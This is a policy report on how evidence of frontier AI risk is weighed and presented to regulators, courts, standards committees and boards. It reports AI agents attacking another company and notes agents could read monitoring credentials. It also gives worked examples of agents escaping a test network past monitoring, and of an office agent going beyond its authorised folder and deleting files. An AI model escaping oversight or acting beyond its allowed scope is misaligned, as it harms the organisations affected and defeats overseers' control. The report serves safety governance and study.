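- A good record can hide a serious danger. The space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.
- Companies have a reason not to write warnings down, because an opposing lawyer may later find them. Common legal advice tells them to be careful about exactly this.

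A high standard of proof therefore favours whoever holds the data. A developer can say that nobody has proved its model dangerous while withholding the test results that might prove it. Casper and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which spent years asking for more research. They also point out that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to technology companies. The article later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. These ties are a reason to read the article carefully but don't make its argument wrong.

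Casper and colleagues' solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with a model, from process rules, which govern how developers work. Banning a model's release is a substantive rule, while requiring developers to register it or report incidents is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, and by their count the EU had nine in place in February 2025, while the United States had only a government AI institute.

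This seems right for registration, which costs a frontier developer very little. It is less clearly right for outside testing, which can cost a lot and gives attackers another organisation to target. Both sides want government to help gather evidence, and they disagree mainly about what to do while it is being gathered.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert report published in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), falls between them. Its three leaders and two lead writers were hardly neutral, since they all signed a 2025 *Science* article on evidence-based AI policy, which *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites. But the report defines evidence broadly enough to answer much of the criticism. It argues that policymakers can rely on simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as well as on harm that has already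 happened, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode.

The California report also recommended public disclosure, access for outside testers, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm. These are largely the process rules that Casper and colleagues want, and California enacted several of them in SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues were more cautious about substantive rules. They told policymakers to focus on marginal risk and took no position on any particular bill.

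### When acting is worthwhile

As a simple rule, the evidence is strong enough to justify acting when the probability of harm is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid.

Suppose delaying a model's release by three months would cost $20 million. The delay would give engineers time to fix a flaw that might otherwise cause an accident with $2 billion in damage. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above 1% ($20 million ÷ $2 billion). If the engineers had only an even chance of fixing the flaw in time, the delay would only halve the expected damage, and the threshold would rise to 2%.

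New evidence can justify a delay by raising the probability of an accident. Suppose experts first put the chance of the accident at 0.2%, which is too low to justify a delay. A test then gives a result that is 15 times as likely from a model that would cause the accident as from one that would not. This raises the chance to about 3%, and the developer should now delay. The delay will probably prove unnecessary, because the chance of no accident is still 97%, but it is the right decision at the time. A developer that did not delay until the accident was more likely than not would accept an expected loss of up to $1 billion to save $20 million.

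The same example supports the case for process rules. At the original 0.2% chance of an accident, the expected loss from releasing the model is $4 million. If a $1 million test could reliably show whether the flaw would cause an accident, the developer could test first and delay only if the result was bad. The total expected cost would be about $1.04 million, so the test is worthwhile even though an immediate delay is not. In this example, testing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above about 0.05%, one-twentieth of the threshold for an immediate delay.

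Critics doubt that anyone can supply the probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers quoted by Casper and colleagues, think it is meaningless to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks) because there is no past data. This is a serious problem, but applying the rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above or below the threshold. But when reasonable estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, people who agree on the rule will still disagree about the decision.

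Developers and governments can avoid some of this argument by agreeing in advance what they will do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises, like those in safety frameworks, that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, with a delay if they are not ready. People can make such a promise without agreeing on how soon a model will have the capability, but they still have to agree on how to test for it. A company can also abandon the promise later, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

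### Why one finding moves some centres and not others

Centres of policymaking can react differently to the same finding because they face different consequences. In the example above, the developer pays for most of the delay but might expect to pay only $200 million of the damage, because its liability is limited. Its threshold is then 10%, so a 3% chance would justify a delay for the public but not for directors who considered only profit. An elected attorney general has a reason to set his threshold too low, because voters may blame him for an accident but will rarely notice the cost of a delay.

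Centres also have different standards of proof. The table shows what a 3% chance of the $2 billion accident would mean to each.

| Centre | What it needs | What it can do with a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Civil court | Facts that are more likely than not, including that the developer caused the harm | Award no damages yet; after an accident, it may find that ignoring the chance was careless |
| Regulator | A legal power, and reasons that fit the evidence | Act, if the statute covers risks of this size and the agency explains its estimate |
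| Standards committee | Consensus on the wording | Very little until members agree on how to measure the danger |
| Company board | An informed decision, made in good faith | Delay the release or go ahead |

The "more likely than not" standard applies to the facts and not to the size of the risk, so it is less of an obstacle to safety than it sounds. A plaintiff has to show that the developer probably knew about the 3% chance, but not that the accident was probable. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the injury, which is almost the same as the decision rule above. A court can therefore hold a developer responsible for ignoring a small chance of a very large loss, but usually only after the loss has happened.

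Regulators can act earlier if they explain their reasons. American courts can overturn an agency's decision if those reasons don't connect the facts to its choice. In 1976, a federal appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency reduce the lead in petrol even though the evidence of harm was uncertain. Four years later, the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the agency had not found a significant risk at existing levels. The leading opinion suggested that a one in a billion chance of death was clearly not significant, but that one in a thousand might well be.

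The wording of the statute therefore matters a lot. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model that poses an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a 3% chance of an accident within the next year is not imminent, even though the decision rule would clearly favour a delay.

Standards committees and boards have no fixed standard of proof. A committee can reject a well-supported finding because some members prefer another test. A board can stop a release on a suspicion, or approve one despite strong evidence of danger. This makes a board the easiest centre to persuade with early evidence, but the least predictable.

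OpenAI changed how it trains its models within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, but the AI Office was still asking questions in November, when California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". California needed enough evidence to make credible allegations when it filed, but it will have to prove them to win.

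### A safety case in full

Researchers and developers need a way to present evidence that all of these centres can use, and the best candidate is the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to a model's development as well as its release.

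A safety case has a claim, an argument for it and the evidence the argument relies on. A good one also lists the doubts that would defeat the argument if they proved justified. Here is a small, invented safety case for a test like the ones that went wrong in July.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A one-day cyber test with 20 agents has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a break-in at another organisation |
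| Scope | One version of the model, on one isolated network, on 3 March 2027 |
| Argument | A break-in can happen only if an agent escapes from the network and the monitoring system fails to stop it in time. The chance of an escape is at most 2%, and the chance that monitoring then fails is at most 5%. Multiplied together, these give 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Evidence on escapes | No agent escaped in 150 full rehearsals on a copy of the network. With 95% confidence, the chance of an escape is below about 2% |
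| Evidence on monitoring | Staff staged 100 escapes, and the system stopped 99 in time. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is below about 5% |
| Doubt: agents may behave better in rehearsals | Reviewers found no sign in the agents' reasoning that they recognised a rehearsal, but this does not rule it out |
| Doubt: staged escapes may be easier to catch | A separate team designed half of them without telling the monitoring staff |
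| Doubt: one flaw may defeat both safeguards | Monitoring runs on separate machines, and the separate team could not reach them from the test network |
| When the case lapses | The model, network or monitoring system changes, or an agent escapes |

The most serious concern is that one flaw could defeat both safeguards. If the same weakness let an agent escape and switch off the monitoring, the chance of a break-in could be as high as 2%, twenty times the limit. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI's agents had been able to read credentials for its monitoring tool. A reader who saw only the final figure of 1 in 1,000 would not know about this risk.

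A regulator could include the safety case's argument in its reasons, and a standards committee could turn the rehearsals into a test method. Directors could read the claim and the doubts before deciding. After an accident, a court would have a dated record of what the developer knew. But the safety case doesn't show that a 1 in 1,000 chance is acceptable, so somebody has to choose that limit, ideally before seeing the results.

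### What AI safety cases have achieved

Most of the early work consists of templates and sketches. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere set out how a developer might argue that a model lacked the skill for serious cyberattacks, or that monitoring would catch a model that was trying to do harm. The sketches show what a developer would have to prove, but nobody had to rely on them when deciding on a real release.

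A safety case also reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to show that a model is safe enough before going ahead. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025 when, according to Bommasani and colleagues, it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. An overseer who waited for proof of danger would not have added them.

OpenAI moved in the same direction after the Hugging Face attack. In August, it was holding off on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The run was to stay on hold until OpenAI had "more evidence of alignment", judged by a standard it had set for itself. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing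 any such run on a frontier model.

The details are fairly demanding, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The training team writes a case that covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
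3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. The board's safety committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a security flaw, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect immediately.

The dissenting report may be the most valuable part, because people who write safety cases usually want approval. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had missed the danger. Someone whose job is to find such mistakes is more likely to notice them. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto would still work for OpenAI, and a pause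 could cost the company a lot of money.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required models to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. The post credits these requirements with slowing releases. But it says only that the company's decisions "may be" reviewed with its internal advisory group and overseen by the board's committee, which can't catch mistakes in decisions it doesn't see.

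### Where reviewers find them weak

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A new AI model may have abilities that the last one lacked, so evidence about the old model can quickly go out of date. Engineers who test a valve thousands of times, by contrast, can expect the next one to behave the same way.

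*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the wider field, found no stable scientific consensus and concluded that developers' safety practices often don't fit established methods of risk management, and may even undermine them. If specialists can't agree on what a test proves, a tidy argument based on it may give readers too much confidence.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or its release to customers. The November reviews partly fill this gap, though a safety review could be much less thorough than a safety case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

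Whether OpenAI does so will depend partly on who checks. The outside assessments it announced in November could help, because they examine some of the evidence that a safety case would rely on. ITPro reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Brundage would go further and have companies write safety cases that the public can criticise. He also suggests making each model's safety case part of a larger one for the whole organisation, which would cover matters such as whistleblower protection. Developers would have to redact some security details, but they could still publish the claim, the main argument and their unresolved doubts.

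### What shared evidence bodies can and cannot settle

A legislator who reads one developer's safety case still needs to know whether other experts would accept it. The International AI Safety Report gives governments a common starting point. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led the first full edition, published in January 2025. According to Bommasani and colleagues, 96 experts contributed, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the United Nations.

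The first edition separated risks by the strength of the evidence. It found clear evidence of harm from scams, biased output and breaches of privacy. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but still unclear. It also recorded where experts disagreed, so a company or a campaign group can't easily present its own opinion as the consensus. Small countries and state legislatures benefit most from this work, because they lack the resources to review the research themselves.

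But the International AI Safety Report goes out of date quickly. In 2025, most experts agreed that models could not carry out multi-day programming projects on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on another company for three days. A second edition appeared in February 2026, but even a yearly report will miss some important changes, which is one reason for shorter updates such as the UN panel's brief. Governments that all rely on one report will also share any mistakes in it.

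The report also can't decide how much evidence a government should require before acting. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may waste effort on measures that prove unnecessary, and waiting may leave society unprepared. Two governments can accept every finding in the report and still act differently, because one is more afraid of an accident and the other of losing an industry. The report does not assess whether a particular company may release a particular model next week.

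Agreement on what counts as good evidence would make those decisions easier to compare. In September, OpenAI called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The blogger thezvi says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI safety by early 2027. These companies know more about the tests than almost anyone else, but they would benefit from a standard that is easy to meet.

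The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that an earlier OpenAI proposal for federal law described the preemption of state law in much more detail than the measurement methods and thresholds. If Congress passed such a law before anyone had settled those methods, developers would be protected from state rules at once, but the evidence they had to provide in return would still be undefined. Lawmakers could avoid this by delaying preemption until an independent body had approved the tests.

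## How to present one safety finding to several venues

A finding about a frontier model may matter to a regulator, a standards committee, a court and a company board. Each needs a different document, but a researcher who writes all four separately will probably make slightly different claims in each. It is safer to write one core document, finalise it, and then base a short version for each venue on it.

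In an invented example, three university researchers test an AI agent that works on office files. They forbid it to touch anything outside a named folder. In 12 of 200 runs (6%), the agent exceeds its authorised scope by opening or changing files elsewhere. The 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, is about 3.5% to 10.2%.

### The forms that already exist

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI models and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to enter much the same information repeatedly. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Only two included a question about whether the flaw was already public, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide what to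 deal with first.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form that can send one report to several developers, security bodies and incident databases. It has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It could save a researcher a lot of typing, but it does not format reports for regulators such as the AI Office. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it gets flaws fixed sooner.

### The core document

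*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a good starting point for the core. It is a reporting standard, written in consultation with 23 experts, for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of its questions suit other tests too. These include which exact version the testers used, which safeguards were on, how well the graders agreed, and what result would have disproved the conclusion. The standard covers only the reporting, so a poor test can still score well if the report describes it fully.

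The table shows a core document for the invented finding.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Under ordinary settings, version 2.1 of the agent sometimes opens or changes files outside its authorised scope |
| Model and access | Version 2.1, through the developer's public interface, 11 to 14 January 2027, with the usual safeguards on; no access to the developer's records |
| Method | 200 different office tasks, one run each; the team wrote the scoring rules before the test |
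| Result | 12 of 200 runs went out of scope (6%; 95% interval about 3.5% to 10.2%); the agent deleted files in three of the 12 |
| Judgement calls | Two reviewers agreed on 194 runs, including eight out-of-scope runs; a third reviewer counted four of the six disputed runs as out of scope |
| Comparison | Version 2.0 went out of scope in 5 of 200 similar tasks; chance could explain the difference |
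| What would disprove the claim | Another team repeats the test on version 2.1 and finds no out-of-scope runs |
| Limits | The team invented the tasks, and customers' work may differ; the test does not explain the behaviour |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer gave the team $10,000 in computing credits; one researcher used to work for a rival |
| Data for replication | All tasks, transcripts and scores, except for a confidential annex |
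| Disclosure record | Who has received which version, and when |

The judgement calls affect the result. The rate would be 4% if the team counted only the runs on which both reviewers agreed, and 7% if it also counted every disputed run. If the team records these calls, as Martino Lena wants developers to do, every venue can see that somebody made a choice.

Readers need the number of tasks as well as the number of runs. If the team had repeated 40 tasks five times each, runs of the same task would probably have had similar results. The 200 runs would then provide less information than single runs of 200 different tasks, and the interval would be too narrow.

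### What helps officials use research

Nobody seems to have tested how officials respond to frontier AI findings, so the best evidence comes from other subjects. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied people attending development workshops or working at development banks. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid staff. Participants estimated how well a programme such as free school meals would work, saw new results and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the results and the width of the confidence intervals.

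The 378 people in the analysis changed their minds more after good news than bad, and paid too little attention to the intervals. Their final ranges were about 31% narrower than the evidence justified. In a further experiment, people responded better to differences in precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent intervals. A researcher should therefore write "12 of 200 runs" before "6%", and reserve the interval for readers who will use it.

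Short summaries are easier to read, but they may not change decisions. *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?* (Petkovic, Welch and colleagues, 2018) reviewed six randomised trials and found that summaries made little or no difference to whether officials used the evidence. In one trial, 77 health professionals in Kenya received either a full review alone, the review with a table of findings, or a layered version with one page, then a longer narrative, then the full review. The participants found the layered version more accessible than the review alone, but it did not make them better at answering questions about the evidence. The improved accessibility is still a good reason to put a single page in front of the core document.

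Different readers may also prefer different openings. In another trial in the review, legislators said they were more likely to use a brief on breast cancer screening if it focused on state data, while their staff preferred a story with the same data. A version for a legislature could therefore start with the count, then give one transcript in which the agent deleted a file. Only 35% of the people contacted for that trial responded, so these preferences may not be typical.

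Personal contact looks more promising. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues describe a trial with 96 offices in the US Congress. They asked some offices what they needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with suitable researchers. The other offices received publicly available research. About 23% more of the offices with meetings than of the others introduced bills that mentioned research. The trial did not measure whether those bills were any better.

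Email can also have some effect. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, sent short fact sheets on problems related to the pandemic to 3,034 state legislators and compared them with 1,016 who received none. The recipients published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language. But a post is a much smaller effect than a policy decision. The fact sheets also summarised bodies of research, so a team with a single result should say how it fits with earlier studies.

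Officials can act on research more easily when they get something ready to use. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, which found that mayors would pay to learn research results. When researchers told mayors that reminder letters increased tax payments and gave them template letters, the mayors' municipalities became about 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. For a standards committee, the equivalent of a template letter is a finished clause.

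### A submission to a regulator

The invented team could send the AI Office this submission:

> Version 2.1 of the developer's office agent opened or changed files outside its authorised scope in 12 of 200 test runs (6%; 95% interval about 3.5% to 10.2%). We used the public interface with the usual safeguards on. Customers in the EU can buy this version. We know of no harm to a customer, so this is not an incident report. We ask the Office to request the developer's own records of out-of-scope actions and, if they show a similar problem, to test the agent itself. We told the developer on 18 January and attach its reply. The developer gave us $10,000 in computing credits.

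The AI Office can also request corrective measures, but a finding from 12 runs on invented tasks is a better reason to ask questions than to withdraw a product.

Officials may also want to know why the finding matters where they work. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred studies from places like their own. The team could therefore tell the AI Office how European customers use the agent, as long as it does not imply that it tested those uses.

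### A test and wording for a standards committee

The version for a standards committee turns the finding into a method that other people can use:

> One agent went out of scope in 12 of 200 runs (6%; 95% interval about 3.5% to 10.2%). We therefore propose replacing "The provider shall ensure that the agent respects its authorised scope" with "The provider shall test each new version of the agent by the method in Annex B and shall report the result to the customer." In the proposed test, the agent is given at least 200 different tasks, each with a written limit on which files it may use, and runs each task once with the usual safeguards on. Two reviewers independently mark any action outside the limit. The tester reports the number of out-of-scope runs, the total number of runs and the 95% interval.

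This version leaves out the developer's name, because the clause would apply to every provider and members might otherwise argue about one company. The team should still say that it tested only one agent.

Committee members will probably ask whether 200 runs are enough. If an agent stayed within its scope in all 200, its true rate of leaving scope could still plausibly be as high as about 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, a provider would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. The committee has to decide whether the added assurance justifies the extra runs.

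### An expert report or an amicus brief

Suppose an accounting firm sues the developer after losing some of its files. The lead researcher's expert report could include this passage:

> I tested version 2.1, which the plaintiff also used. It opened or changed files outside its authorised scope in 12 of 200 runs (6%; 95% interval about 3.5% to 10.2%), and it deleted files in three of those 12. In my opinion, the agent can delete files outside its authorised scope under ordinary settings without being instructed to. My tests do not show what happened on the plaintiff's computers on 4 December 2026. The computer logs would be better evidence of that. The plaintiff pays me $300 an hour, and the developer gave my team $10,000 in computing credits.

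US federal rules also require a paid expert to list the data she considered, her qualifications and the cases in which she recently testified.

An expert's opinion has to fit the question before the court, and broad warnings about AI often do not. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's side called computer scientist Stuart Russell as an expert, and OpenAI tried to exclude his evidence as unreliable. The judge allowed most of it but barred his opinion on how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, according to Piedmont Exedra. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* adds that his testimony about AI's dangers did not show that OpenAI had broken a specific promise.

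If the accounting firm's case reached an appeals court, the team could instead use an amicus brief to explain its published result:

> The 6% rate is the share of runs that went out of scope, not the share of customers affected. If the rate applied to a customer's own tasks and runs were independent, a customer who used the agent ten times would have about a 46% chance of at least one out-of-scope run.

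The brief should also say that customers' tasks may carry a different risk, so that nobody mistakes the 46% for a measurement.

### A one-page board memo

The developer's board needs to know what to decide and by when:

> We seek a decision by 12 February to require a person to approve every file change that version 2.1 makes, until a new test finds no more than two out-of-scope runs in 400. The agent opened or changed files outside its authorised scope in 12 of 200 runs (6%; 95% interval about 3.5% to 10.2%), and deleted files in three of them. Customers' tasks may produce a different rate, and we cannot tell whether version 2.1 is worse than version 2.0. Requiring approval will make the agent slower to use, and management should estimate the lost sales before the meeting. The alternative is to block other folders with ordinary access controls, so that safety does not depend on the agent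 following instructions. The head of safety will report the new test result by 12 March.

Two out-of-scope runs in 400 would put the upper end of the confidence interval at about 1.8%. The alternative may well be better, since access controls could prevent the problem with little burden on customers.

### What stays the same and what changes

Every version should come with the core document and repeat the count, the number of runs, the interval and the wording of the claim exactly. "Went out of scope" describes what the team saw, but "escaped" suggests the agent broke through a security barrier, and "violation" might suggest to a judge that somebody broke the law.

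| | Regulator | Standards committee | Court | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the reader | Is there a reason to investigate? | How should every provider test for this? | Does the evidence help to decide this case? | What should the company do now? |
| What the researcher offers | A request for records and perhaps a test | A method and a clause | An opinion or an explanation | A decision with a deadline |
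| Most important limit | No known harm to customers | Only one agent tested | No proof of what happened to the plaintiff | Customers' tasks may differ |
| Detail left to the core | Full list of tasks | Developer's name | Policy proposals | Scoring disputes |

Researchers may also want to adapt the message to a reader's politics. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, found that state legislators' response to economic evidence and local data depended on their party. It is reasonable to lead with costs for one reader and injuries for another if both are true, but not to give them different estimates of the danger. Either reader could easily see the other's copy.

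### Whom to tell first

Researchers should usually tell the developer first, because the developer can fix the problem and may spot a mistake, such as an overlooked setting that gave the agent access to the other folders. Before making contact, they should save the transcripts and give a dated copy of the core to someone outside their team, because the original test may be impossible to repeat once the developer changes the agent.

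The team should also tell the developer when it will publish. In software security, the CERT Coordination Center normally discloses a flaw 45 days after reporting it to the company, while Google's Project Zero usually allows 90 days for a fix. The team in this example chooses 45 days.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Fix the core document and store the evidence |
| 18 January | Send the core to the developer and ask for a reply within two weeks |
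| 1 February | Correct any mistakes; send the memo to the board and the submission to the AI Office |
| 19 February | Send the test and wording before the standards committee's consultation closes |
| 4 March | Publish the core without the confidential annex |
| 15 June | Serve the expert report, 90 days before a trial on 13 September |

The team should not miss another venue's deadline because of the developer's timetable. If the standards consultation had closed on 25 January, the team could have submitted the test method without naming the developer or describing the result. Courts are less flexible. In US federal cases, expert reports are normally due at least 90 days before trial unless the judge sets another date. Amicus briefs in federal appeals are usually due within seven days after the main brief they support is filed.

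Urgent danger changes the order in which the team should report the finding. If the agent were deleting patients' records in several hospitals, the team should alert the hospitals, the developer and a public authority on the same day. It should label the warning as preliminary and separate what it has seen from what it suspects. The team could also go to a regulator first if the developer had ignored an earlier warning or seemed likely to destroy evidence.

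### Contracts, whistleblowers and dangerous details

A researcher who gets special access to a model often has to sign a confidentiality agreement. Before signing, she should ask for the right to publish after a fixed period and to report serious danger to the authorities at any time. These terms are much harder to negotiate after she has found something embarrassing.

A 2016 US law protects people from trade secret liability when they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Reporting the hypothetical finding might not qualify, because an agent can act outside its scope without anyone breaking a law. The team should therefore get legal advice before sending a regulator anything covered by a confidentiality agreement.

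Employees have other protections, but these can depend on whom they tell first. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors as well as employees, and lets them report a breach to their company or directly to an authority. Someone who goes to the press first generally loses this protection, unless the danger to the public is imminent or an official report would probably lead to retaliation or no action. The employee protections in California and Illinois would not cover an outside researcher who tests a model through its public interface. Such a researcher should also check whether the developer's terms of use allow the test.

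Details that would help people misuse the agent belong in the confidential annex, even though leaving them out of the published version makes the study harder to check. An example would be a short phrase that made the agent go out of scope much more often. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving hazardous details to an independent third party, such as a public AI security institute, and publishing a statement from it. The institute should state exactly what it checked, because reading the annex is much weaker confirmation than repeating the test.

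The annex may not stay confidential everywhere. Someone could ask a regulator for it under freedom of information rules, and the other side in a lawsuit could demand it. The team should mark it as hazardous, ask the regulator how it will handle the annex, and ask the court to restrict who can read it.

### When one venue quotes another

A statement made for one audience can reach all the others. Suppose the lead researcher tells a legislative hearing that the agent "routinely ignores its instructions", and later writes in her expert report that the agent went out of scope in 6% of runs. The developer's lawyer could read both statements to the jury and ask which one she believes. The report can also weaken her testimony to the legislators, who may wonder why she left out the doubts she expressed in the report.

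A colleague could prevent many of these problems by comparing each version with the core. The colleague should look for stronger verbs, omitted limits, and counts given without the total number of runs. Answers to spoken questions are harder to control, so the researcher should prepare a few in advance, including "we can't conclude that from our test."

Corrections need to reach every venue too. If the team found that one task had accidentally given the agent wider permission, the result would fall to 11 of the remaining 199 runs, or about 5.5%. The change is small, but the team should send a new version of the core to everyone on the disclosure record so that the regulator and the court don't use different numbers for the same test.

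### How one study fared in several venues

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. The products were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The companies received the results before publication. A follow-up study by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three had released new versions within seven months, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not tested, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. This suggests that the original study helped cause the improvement.

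Amazon disputed the follow-up, saying that guessing someone's gender was a different task from matching a face to an identity, and that the researchers had not used the latest version of its software. A clear claim and an exact version number let outsiders judge whether these objections were fair, though they would not have prevented the dispute.

Congress and the US standards institute, NIST, responded in different ways. Buolamwini testified before a House committee in May 2019. Members of both parties there supported limits on face recognition, but that session of Congress ended without passing a general restriction. In December 2019, NIST published its own tests of 189 face-matching algorithms. Many made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. The tests were valuable because they provided separate evidence about face matching, the task that mattered most to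 the police.

### Where the method can fail

One danger is that people count the same study several times. If the AI Office asks questions about the invented finding, a standards committee cites it and a plaintiff's expert describes it, a legislator may think that three bodies have confirmed it. Suppose she first thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent has a serious flaw, and that the test result is five times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't. One such result should raise her estimate to about 5%. If she mistakes four reports of the test for four independent tests, she will raise it to about 86%.

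The team can reduce this risk by giving the study a reference number and stating in every version that it describes the same test. Reviewers of medical research already check for such duplicates. Petkovic and colleagues, for instance, found seven articles but counted six trials, because two articles described the same trial. The team should also encourage someone else to repeat the test, since a second result would add far more than another summary.

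If the shared core is wrong or exaggerated, it can spread the mistake to every venue at once. Before sending it out, the team should ask a critic from outside the project to look for another explanation of the result. The team should also avoid headlines such as "new agent more than twice as likely to go out of scope", because 12 of 200 compared with 5 of 200 is weak evidence that the new version is worse.

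A small team may not have time for every venue. A standards committee can take years of meetings, and a lawsuit can involve weeks of preparation and cross-examination. In the congressional trial, trained staff found interested offices, prepared researchers and arranged meetings, so a team of three should not expect the same results on its own.

If the invented team could approach only one venue after contacting the developer, it should probably choose the board. The remedy requires few resources, the decision could come within weeks, and the memo takes a day to write. If the board refused or did not reply, the team should try the AI Office next, because it can demand the records the team cannot see. The standards proposal could wait until another laboratory had repeated the test, although the team might then miss the current consultation.
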